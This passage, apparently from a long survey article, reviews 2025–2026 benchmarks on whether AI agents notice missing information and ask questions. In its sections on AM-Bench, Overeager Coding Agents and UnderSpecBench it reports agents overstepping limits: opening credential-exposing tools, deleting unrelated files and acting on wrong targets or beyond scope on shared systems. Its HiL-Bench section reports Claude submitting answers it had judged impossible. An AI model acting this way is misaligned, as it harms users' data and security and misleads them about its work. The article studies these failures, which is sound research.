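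|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
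| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |

Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% with full information and 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask.

Recall of about 60% sounds respectable, but the agent needs every answer in the same run. Database tasks have four gaps on average. If Claude found each with a probability of 0.62, independently of the others, its expected pass@3 would be

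$$1 - (1 - 0.62^4)^3 \approx 0.38$$

Its actual score was 38%. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini, which matches its actual score. These matches are partly luck, since the calculation assumes that the agent makes no mistakes once it has the answers. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the calculation gives less than 1%, but the model scored 17%, perhaps because the gaps it found were concentrated in a few tasks. Still, the calculation shows how an agent that overlooks a moderate share of gaps can fail most of its tasks.

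Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type and found that the models failed in different ways. The two OpenAI models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without any sign of doubt, and asked fewer than two questions per task. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. In another, it wrote a query using a column that, according to the documentation, didn't exist in the production database. The question tool hardly changed how these models failed, perhaps because they seldom noticed that anything was missing.

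Claude often noticed the gap. It was the only model that wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, but it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. It also used two to five times as much text as the other models while exploring, often without running the query it needed. Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, averaging 6.6 per task, and many were too broad. It tended to stall without the tool. With the tool, it acted more often but made more errors in what it ran.

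On programming tasks the models differed less, and none asked about more than 38% of the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they can fill almost any gap with a plausible default. A missing local definition, such as what a particular school district means by "overcrowded", is easier to notice.

They conclude that each failure pattern comes from the model, not the tasks. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests. For example, Claude knowingly submitted a bad answer in 45% of one category of its database failures, but that category has only 20 cases.

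### From 24% to 80% within 2026

The company behind the benchmark, Scale AI, keeps a public ranking. In early June, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed eight models by pass@3 on the programming and database tasks combined. By 22 October, the leading scores on the Scale Labs site were far higher:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.3% |
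| June | Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| October | Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% |
| October | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |

The October overview doesn't name its metric, but it is probably still pass@3 over the whole benchmark. Muse Wonder's score of 79.67% is 239 out of 300, which is consistent with a share of tasks solved. Its margin of 4.17 points matches the upper margin of the Wilson interval, a standard error range for proportions, and the June margins follow the same formula. An average of Ask-F1 scores would be unlikely to match it. However, we can't tell from these figures whether the number of runs per task changed from three to one.

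Better programming skill alone can explain little of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 already solved about 80% of the tasks when given full information.

One obvious explanation is that newer models ask better questions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. This is the developer's own description, but it's plausible because Elfeki and colleagues had shown that a model can be trained to ask more useful questions. The improvement in asking may also be smaller than the scores suggest. With four gaps per task, the calculation above gives a pass@3 of 38% for an agent that finds 62% of the gaps and 79% for one that finds 80%. The change must have been larger on programming tasks. Even if Muse Wonder solved all 150 database tasks, it must have solved at least 89 of the 150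 programming tasks, or 59%, compared with 12% for the best model in April.

Another possibility is that developers trained on the benchmark. Scale has published 200 of the 300 tasks and kept the other 100 private. Its site accepts a model only the first time the developer encounters the prompts, but that seems hard to enforce for tasks that are free to download. If Muse Wonder solved all 200 public tasks because its developer had trained on them, it would still have solved 39 of the 100 private ones, a higher rate than any model achieved on the full benchmark in June. Under the same assumption, GPT-6 Astra would have solved no private tasks, because its score corresponds to fewer than 200 tasks. There is no evidence that this extreme case happened, but separate scores for the private tasks would show whether it did.

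A model trained on HiL-Bench's public tasks could also gain an advantage without memorising any answers. It would learn that every task has several gaps and that narrow, single questions get replies. The system prompt already includes the fact that a knowledgeable person is available. The model might therefore ask well in HiL-Bench and still not know when to ask a developer about log files.

Newer models may also be better at guessing. The necessity check showed that the gaps stopped the reference models, but a stronger model might infer some of the missing answers. Running the October models without the question tool would test this.

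Even if the rise is entirely real, a person who gives an agent a job once should expect it to succeed less than 79.7% of the time. If the three runs are independent, a pass@3 of 79.7% is consistent with a single-run success rate anywhere from 41%, if failures are spread evenly over all the tasks, to 80%, if the same few tasks always fail.

Results on planning tasks are less encouraging. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four frontier models in November on 43 tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A conventional optimisation program determined which missing facts would change the best plan, and Zhou added similarly worded facts that would not. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, a small difference which suggests that they had little sense of what they needed to know. Their first plans were unworkable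 on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had full information. Zhou describes the work as ongoing, and the scores aren't comparable with those on HiL-Bench.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separately measured whether agents failed to notice a gap, asked a poor question or misused a good answer, which a score for completed tasks can't distinguish. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each of the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-Bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, as a short summary without the crucial details. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and the names of the files that needed changing.

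Four of the six models tested are from 2024, so their results are out of date. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, came out in 2025.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models notice gaps by giving each one a mix of full reports and summaries and recording whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows the share of reports on which each model chose correctly whether to ask, where chance is 50%.

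| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen and Llama scored about the same for opposite reasons. Qwen never asked a question under any prompt, while Llama, when encouraged to ask, did so almost every time, including for about 93% or more of the reports that were already complete. DeepSeek became less accurate when the prompt urged it to ask. Claude Sonnet 4, at its best, missed 18% of the incomplete reports, even though these were summaries of a few lines that look very different from full bug reports.

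For the rest of the study, the prompt required the agent to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 then achieved 89% of its full-information score, the two older Claude models up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Agents recovered much less in HiL-Bench, where they decided for themselves whether to ask, which supports the view that this decision is a large part of the problem. The comparison is loose, because the gaps in Ambig-SWE are present from the start and its simulated user will answer any question that the full report covers.

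Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimated how much the agent learned from each exchange by comparing numerical representations of the information it had before and after. Qwen learned about as much from six questions as Claude Sonnet 4 did from four. Claude looked through the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked immediately, including about things it could have found in the code. DeepSeek asked for implementation details that someone reporting a bug might not know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, and learned the least. The measure gives all information equal weight, so it can't show whether the agent learned the one fact it needed.

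Agents also differed in how they used the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. Qwen sometimes wasted the user's answer by asking which file to change and then searching the code for it anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it had asked for the location and 55% of the others, though this difference may arise because Qwen chose when to ask and did so on harder problems.

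Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-Bench Verified because frontier models had memorised many of its problems. A model that remembers the original report can fill a gap without asking, so Ambig-SWE may understate how much a model needs to ask on new problems.

### When is a missing fact worth a question?

Deleting a phrase from a request doesn't always create a need to ask. In LHAW, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026, the researchers found out by running agents on the damaged task. A language model first divided each request into pieces of information. It rated how badly the task would suffer without each piece and how easily an agent could guess it, and then removed one or two of the most important pieces. Pu and colleagues sorted the results by what happened over repeated runs:

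- If every run failed, the missing information was outcome-critical.
- If some runs succeeded and the outcomes varied, the gap was divergent.
- If the agents reliably filled in the missing information, the gap was benign.

They also excluded requests that had become different but complete tasks. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which an agent can carry out without asking anything.

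The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro. The benign variants matter because HiL-Bench has no equivalent. An agent that asks about a benign gap interrupts the user for something it could have worked out.

To measure efficiency, Pu and colleagues divided the improvement in the score by the number of questions:

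$$\text{Gain/Q} = \frac{\text{percentage points gained with the user available}}{\text{total questions asked}}$$

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions over 300 runs, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions. The next table compares four models from late 2025 on two of the sources. "Asks" is the share of runs in which the agent asked at least one question, and the gains are in pass@3.

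| Model | MCP-Atlas: asks | Gain | Gain/Q | SWE-Bench Pro: asks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | +31 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | +32 | 0.17 | 11% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | +32 | 0.07 | 81% | +22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | +21 | 0.15 | 0% | −1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in nearly three quarters of its runs on MCP-Atlas but in only one in nine on programming tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked on MCP-Atlas but never on the programming tasks. These results agree with the low recall on programming in HiL-Bench and make it less likely that HiL-Bench's particular gaps caused it. Only GPT-5.2 kept asking on the programming tasks, and although it had looked inefficient on MCP-Atlas, its questions here raised its score from 69% to 91%.

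A high Gain/Q can be misleading, because an agent that asks one excellent question and guesses everything else will look very efficient. The highest value in the study, 0.24, belongs to Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of its runs and gained less than five percentage points. Gain/Q also falls as researchers make more runs, since the agent asks more questions in total for the same gain, so it's only useful for comparing agents on the same set of tasks.

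Pu and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was in a live session and waiting for questions, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The share of intermediate goals it achieved rose by 25.6 points with the first description and by 16.7 with the second. It asked least often about benign gaps with the busy user, at 0.22 times per run, and most often about outcome-critical gaps with the waiting user, at 0.99. So it distinguished to some extent between gaps that mattered and gaps that didn't, and a sentence in the prompt could greatly change how readily it asked.

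Another model reviewed the questions and found that the most common fault was asking several things at once. Among the runs in which each model asked anything, it judged that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash in 8%.

### Search agents that search again

Looking before asking is usually good advice for a programming agent, but it can fail when the uncertainty is about what the user meant. DiscoBench, from researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University, tests this with agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web in several steps. It has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points at which the question is ambiguous, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking*. A description may fit several people or things, apply to several periods or versions, leave open how to rank the candidates, or contain a factual error.

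At each of these points, the agent can continue searching, ask the user or give an answer. If it asks a useful question, a simulated user, played by Gemini 3 Flash, replies with a prepared clue. An agent that chooses the wrong person early may do every later search correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

The team tested eleven models in the first half of 2026. When given no hint that the questions might be ambiguous, the best model, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.8%, and the weakest model named, Qwen3.6 Max, scored 12.3%.

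Agents that searched repeatedly often did worse than agents that just guessed, probably because more searching supplies more facts about each candidate but can't show which one the user had in mind. It may even make the wrong candidate look well supported. Similarly, an agent in the log-file example could read every log on the server and still not learn what the developer means by "old".

### Are removed facts like the gaps real users leave?

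All of these benchmarks rely on gaps that researchers created by removing important details from complete requests. People's vague requests don't usually arise that way, so an agent might handle ordinary vagueness quite differently.

Some of the damaged requests look artificial. One task in LHAW originally asked for spreadsheet values to be "horizontally centered in their cells". After the deletion, it reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which an office worker is unlikely to write. Ambig-SWE prompted GPT-4o to write summaries too abstract for a coding agent to solve the problem from. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the full report.

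Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these summaries with bug reports that human reviewers had judged underspecified. The real reports contained more code, error messages, steps for reproducing the problem, links and unfinished thoughts. Some had as little detail as the summaries, such as a request to implement text printing for one mathematical function that contained almost nothing else. But a typical real report gives the agent more information, and the extra detail makes the gap harder to notice. Ambig-SWE therefore probably overstates how much agents gain by asking and makes it too easy to notice that something is missing.

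The study did not use the real reports because no verified complete version of them exists. Without one, there is no full-information condition, and if an agent did better after asking a question, it would be hard to tell why.

Pu and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from office tasks in three ways to test how wording affects Gemini 3 Flash's performance. Its pass@3 was 29.6% when the information was deleted, 27.5% when a general phrase such as "an appropriate color" replaced it, and 19.2% when a vague reference such as "the file" replaced it. They suggest that a vague reference leads the agent to make a confident assumption, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice. The test covered only one model and variants of 13 office tasks, but the finding matters because people often use phrases like "the file". The published LHAW set uses only deletion, so it may be easier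 than the requests it's meant to represent.

HiL-Bench is the least open to this objection, because its annotators edited the tasks by hand, couldn't leave visible blanks, and had to make each task read like a genuine request. But its selection rules only allow gaps that make the task fail if left unfilled, have one exact answer, and are hard to guess, so asking is always the right response. Many of the gaps people leave are trivial, have a sensible default, or concern something the user hasn't decided yet. A low score on HiL-Bench shows that an agent fails when it needs to ask, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents need to ask in everyday work.

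Researchers also cannot create every kind of gap by removing information. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 with more than 8,000 questions based on misconceptions. In one, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes are still too warm. The request contains everything an agent needs to give a recipe for thicker frosting. Asking which ingredients the person used would get an honest answer but would not stop the frosting from sliding off.

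## When the missing information is a limit on what the agent may do

An agent can have all the information it needs to finish a job and still lack a rule about how to do it. For example, a developer may forget to mention that the audit logs must stay where they are. The agent can finish the job without knowing this rule, whereas a missing goal would have left it with nothing to do and a missing folder name would have made it search.

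A missing limit also gives the agent little to ask about. An agent that needs a folder name can ask "Which folder?", but it has no reason to ask about an unmentioned rule on audit logs unless it already suspects that they are special. Tests that score only finished work can't detect this problem, and HiL-Bench excludes it by design because it includes only gaps that make the task fail.

### Completion and compliance

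In AM-Bench (October 2026), Huang and colleagues score the work and the rules separately. They adapted 48 practical tasks from two existing benchmarks, such as scheduling meetings, transcribing audio and setting directory permissions. Each task has a full version and six reduced ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and GLM-5.3) ran in each of four harnesses, with three runs per version:

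$$48 \text{ tasks} \times 7 \text{ versions} \times 5 \text{ models} \times 4 \text{ harnesses} \times 3 \text{ runs} = 20{,}160$$

A run is complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It is compliant if the log of its actions shows no breach of the task's rules. Most of those rules concern extra tools that the agent can call but doesn't need, and that give access to protected information such as credentials. A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant.

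| Version | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
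| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, agents seldom finished but usually kept to the rules. In some unfinished runs, the agent responded correctly by stopping to ask what the user wanted, but these runs counted as incomplete because nobody replied. With GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 55 of 141 runs ended with the agent asking, while another 57 stayed within the rules but neither asked nor finished.

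When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full information but broke the rules in 95.3% of runs. None of the few compliant runs finished, so the success rate was zero. On completion alone, this version would have ranked first of the seven.

### What the zero shows

Agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the limits were in the instructions, so the zero doesn't mean that they disregard limits. It depends heavily on Huang and colleagues' decision to score every version against the full version's rules, including rules that they had removed and the agent had never seen.

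In the full version of their meeting-scheduling task, the request forbids access to protected profiles and "validation packets", and the packet tool's description includes a warning that the tool exposes credentials and isn't needed. The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition, describes the tool as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task", and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet has followed the request as written, and a careful human assistant might well do the same. The benchmark's construction instructions allow such encouragement in other tasks too, so the zero measures the combined effect of a missing rule and, at least sometimes, encouragement to break it.

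This is a reasonable measure of what happens to the user, though an unfair grade for the agent's judgement, because the agent has read the credentials whether or not anyone told it not to.

The ambiguous-constraint version is a somewhat better test of judgement. In the scheduling task, it still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but presents the restricted tools as part of the submission process. Agents complied in 46.6% of runs. Even here, the agent must distrust a tool description to get the right result.

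Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed the limit without adding an invitation. They gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded whether the agents did more than the user had asked, for example by deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when that statement was removed. Qu and colleagues suspect that an explicit statement lets the agent check its actions against the text, so a benchmark that includes one can't test whether the agent would have found the boundary itself. They used only scenarios that they had found could distinguish cautious from overeager behaviour, so the 17.1% isn't an estimate for everyday use. It does suggest that agents infer many ordinary limits, and that agents' near-total failure on AM-Bench comes partly from how its tasks hide the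 rule.

A fair test of whether agents can infer unstated limits needs limits that they could discover. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios in which exploring could reveal unstated requirements about privacy, accessibility or serious risks. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Agents therefore do sometimes find unstated limits, but they will often fail users who rely on them to do so.

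### Few questions about limits

Agents in AM-Bench asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and in 4.9% when the constraints were missing. Since nobody answered, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have been worth. They kept the result of every run without a question, and replaced the result of every run with one by the average for the same task, model and harness under full information. If $C$ is 1 for a run in which the agent asked and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded, and $F$ is the matching full-information average, the estimate for a run is

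$$(1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

When constraints were missing, the runs in which agents asked had an average $F$ of 64.8%. The 4.9% gain is relative to that average, so it equals about 3.2 percentage points. Most agents never asked, so answers would have helped only the few that did.

The method favors asking questions in two ways. It assumes that any question gets the agent all the missing information, so an agent that asks about a file format is treated as also learning which tools are off limits. It also ignores any violation that came before the question, although an answer can't undo the exposure of a password. The true gain for missing constraints could therefore be even smaller than three points. The estimate for missing goals is more credible, because an agent that asks "What would you like me to produce?" will probably get most of what it needs.

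How often agents asked also depended on the harness. The next table averages the five models in each one.

| Harness | Asked, goal missing | Asked, constraint missing | Asked, average of six reduced versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NullClaw | 51.8% | 12.5% | 26.6% |
| Codex | 24.7% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 30.0% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| OpenClaw | 20.8% | 3.2% | 8.5% |

NullClaw accounts for nearly all the variation in the last column, and the other three harnesses differ less than the models do. Its effect varies by model: DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of reduced runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Huang and colleagues compared whole harnesses rather than varying one setting at a time, so the cause is still unknown. In all four harnesses, agents asked far less often about missing constraints than about missing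 goals.

### Acting on the wrong thing, or on too much

Some limits follow from the request itself. "Delete the old branch" authorizes the agent to delete only one branch, but the agent can't tell where that limit lies without knowing which branch the user meant. UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, measures what agents do when they lack this kind of information. It covers 69 families of DevOps tasks (building, releasing and running software), such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

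Ji and colleagues kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the instruction in three respects. Intent clarity is how plainly the user states the action. Target certainty ranges from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects. Both have four levels. Blast radius is how far a mistake would spread, and its two levels are a contained system and a shared one where nobody can undo the damage. The combinations give 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total.

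They tested five pairings of model and harness in fully autonomous mode, without approval prompts. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or gone beyond the necessary scope. At least one of these happened in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted. Agents often stopped without acting, so as a share of all runs the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

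Target certainty mattered most. The table shows runs in which the agent acted, pooled over the five pairings, at the clearest and vaguest levels of each axis. For blast radius, the two levels are the contained system and the shared one.

| Axis | Correct and within scope | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
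| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Naming the exact object avoids most wrong-target errors, but agents still exceeded the scope in nearly a third of those runs, for instance by using a broader command than necessary. The last row is more worrying because agents were no more careful on shared systems and almost as willing to act on them. They acted in 64.0% of runs on shared systems, compared with 65.5% on contained ones.

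In AM-Bench, by contrast, agents without the right context complied in over 91% of runs. This is compatible with the UnderSpecBench result because the two benchmarks count different things. An AM-Bench agent that consults the wrong data source has usually wasted effort without breaking a rule, while an UnderSpecBench agent that picks the wrong branch has deleted someone's work. When an agent changes things instead of reading them, an unclear target becomes a question of what the agent is allowed to do.

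How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a file or a build output, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks. Ji and colleagues call the last figure a trend because few task families support it. They attribute the higher rates to these tasks going through shared settings. To shorten how long one service keeps its debug logs, for example, an agent may edit a retention rule that also covers other services.

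The results come from small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Each task also has only one action scored as correct, so an agent may occasionally have lost credit for a defensible alternative.

In UnderSpecBench, agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but the blast radius hardly affected how often they asked. Ji and colleagues argue that an unclear target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three failed builds to delete. When a dangerous command has a clear target, the agent has no fact to ask for, but it could ask for permission.

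### Asking what the user means and asking permission

A request for permission differs from a clarifying question because it concerns an action the agent has already chosen. *HINTBench* (2026) separates two errors that illustrate the difference. If a user asks for a comparison of three hotels and the agent books one, the user never authorized the booking. If the user asks the agent to book the best hotel under a certain price and it pays without confirming the date or cancellation policy, the booking was authorized but the agent skipped a necessary check.

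An answer about what an instruction means doesn't always settle what the agent may do, or vice versa. A developer who replies that "old" means "older than a year" hasn't said whether the agent may delete the audit logs. If the developer instead approves a deletion command, they have given permission but may not have noticed that the command includes the audit logs. The agent can address both problems by asking, "This will permanently delete 400 files older than a year, including the audit logs. Go ahead?", provided that it can identify audit logs and treats them as worth mentioning.

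*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that tests both kinds of question in a simulated world of nine everyday apps, including email, shopping and payment apps. In 102 of its 516 tasks, the agent has to clarify the request, for example because the user wants to attach "a workout-related note" and has two. Another 102 turn out to be impossible, as when the user wants an alarm four days before a flight that leaves sooner than that, and the agent has to say so and get a new instruction. Another 102 require approval, and the remaining 210 combine two or three of these needs. To succeed, the agent must ask every necessary question and leave the apps in the right final state.

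The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 writing code to operate the apps, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks overall and 35.7% of the combined ones. GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% overall. Its score rose to 78.1% when Chen and colleagues gave it everything the user knew at the start, and fell to 12.8% when the simulated user refused to tell it anything. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from interacting with the user, though GPT-5.5 still failed more than a fifth of the tasks when it had all the user's information.

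In AppWorld-UL, agents were better at asking for approval than at asking for clarification. Across the six models, the code-writing agents asked 75% to 78% of the necessary questions on approval tasks and 43% to 62% on clarification tasks. In the published approval tasks, the user states when to ask, which may explain why agents did better than in AM-Bench, where they rarely asked about limits. In one task, the user is buying things for a forgetful brother and tells the agent to check with them if the money he sent doesn't match the total price. The agent has to take some care to notice the mismatch, but it doesn't have to realise that a purchase might need approval. AppWorld-UL mainly shows that agents often follow an approval rule they have been given, and is weaker evidence of whether they would ask without one.

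Requiring approval for every action may not be safer, because people soon stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

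Refusing permission is also an imprecise way to communicate a limit. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the boundary. If a developer refuses a command that deletes the audit logs, the agent may conclude that it should compress them instead, because the refusal rules out one command without stating the rule behind it.

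### Cautious defaults

A cautious default is a rule the agent follows unless told otherwise, such as using only the tools the task needs, changing as few objects as possible, and not opening credentials or permanently deleting anything. It helps even when the agent doesn't notice that information is missing. In AM-Bench's scheduling task, neither restricted tool was necessary, so an agent that opened only what it needed could have finished the work and complied with a rule it had never seen. But it would have had to ignore the invitation to use other material, which would be the wrong choice if the user meant that invitation.

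Some evidence suggests that software design can encourage such caution. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that in experiments by Qu and colleagues, permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The comparison covers about 7,500 runs, but the products differ in other ways, so asking first may not explain the whole difference.

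Caution can also mean only that the agent acts less often. In UnderSpecBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code overstepped in 27.0% of all runs, compared with 46.3% for DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode, but it also did the job correctly less often, in 21.4% of runs against 36.8%. When they acted, both were right about 44% of the time, so Haiku did less damage only because it acted less often. Haiku asked a question in 44.5% of runs, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, and in real use an answer might have let it complete some of those tasks correctly.

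A harness can enforce a default so that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A sandbox, for example, restricts the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it work freely within them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but adds that a sandbox works only if someone has configured it correctly. If the audit logs are in the same folder as the ordinary ones, the sandbox doesn't protect them. Ji and colleagues would reserve full autonomy for tasks that change a single contained object, and keep a person involved in changes to shared systems. They also suggest that the operating system intercept destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree, and require outside confirmation. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether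 the user can recover from an action, with stronger warnings when recovery is difficult. People would then see fewer alarming prompts and might read them more carefully.

Defaults work well for limits that nearly every user shares, such as keeping passwords private, but less well for limits specific to one company or job. An agent couldn't learn from a general rule that these particular logs are evidence for an auditor, and a default strict enough to protect every file that might matter would prevent it from clearing the disk. A default of moving old files to an archive folder would let the developer put them back, but it would still break the rule if the audit logs have to stay where they are.

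## Deciding whether to ask, and which question

An agent could estimate, for each request, whether the user's answer would be worth the interruption, rather than apply the same cautious default to all requests of one kind. Decision theorists developed a method for this in the 1960s, and several research groups adapted it to language models in 2025 and 2026. The agent lists the intents the user might have, gives each a probability, scores the questions it could ask, and either asks the best one or acts without asking.

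### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent is told to "delete the old log files" and estimates a probability of 0.6 that this means "older than 30 days" and 0.4 that it means "older than a year". The developer would spend 100 minutes reconstructing what was in the files if the agent deleted too much, but 10 minutes noticing the mistake and repeating the request if it deleted too little.

| Action | Cost if the developer meant 30 days | Cost if the developer meant a year | Expected cost |
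|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files older than 30 days | 0 | 100 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Delete files older than a year | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

If the agent can't ask, it should delete only the files older than a year, even though the developer more probably meant 30 days. This choice loses 6 minutes on average. A truthful answer would save all 6 minutes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formulas. They use utility, where higher is better, so the costs above become negative numbers. Let $b(\theta)$ be the agent's probability for intent $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the utility of action $a$ if the user has that intent. The best the agent can expect if it acts now is

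$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

which is −6 in the example. Each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$ would change the agent's probabilities to a new set, $b_y$. The value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's best option:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent subtracts the time and effort that asking takes from this value. It then asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts without asking if no question has a positive value. In the example, a question that takes the developer two minutes to read and answer has a net value of four minutes.

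The value falls quickly if the reply may be wrong. Suppose the developer misreads the question one time in ten. The agent will hear "30 days" 58% of the time, and in about 7% of those cases the developer really meant a year, so deleting the 30-day files has an expected cost of 6.9. It will hear "a year" the other 42% of the time, and deleting only the year-old files then has an expected cost of 1.4. The average is

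$$0.58 \times 6.9 + 0.42 \times 1.4 \approx 4.6$$

so the answer is worth only 6 − 4.6 = 1.4 minutes, less than the two minutes it takes to get. If more than about 13% of replies are wrong, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent should delete only the year-old files whatever the developer replies.

Asking is also less valuable when the agent can take a reversible action. If archiving everything older than 30 days would waste only one minute under either intent, an answer could save at most that minute, so the agent shouldn't take two minutes of the developer's time to ask.

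### Why more information can be worth less

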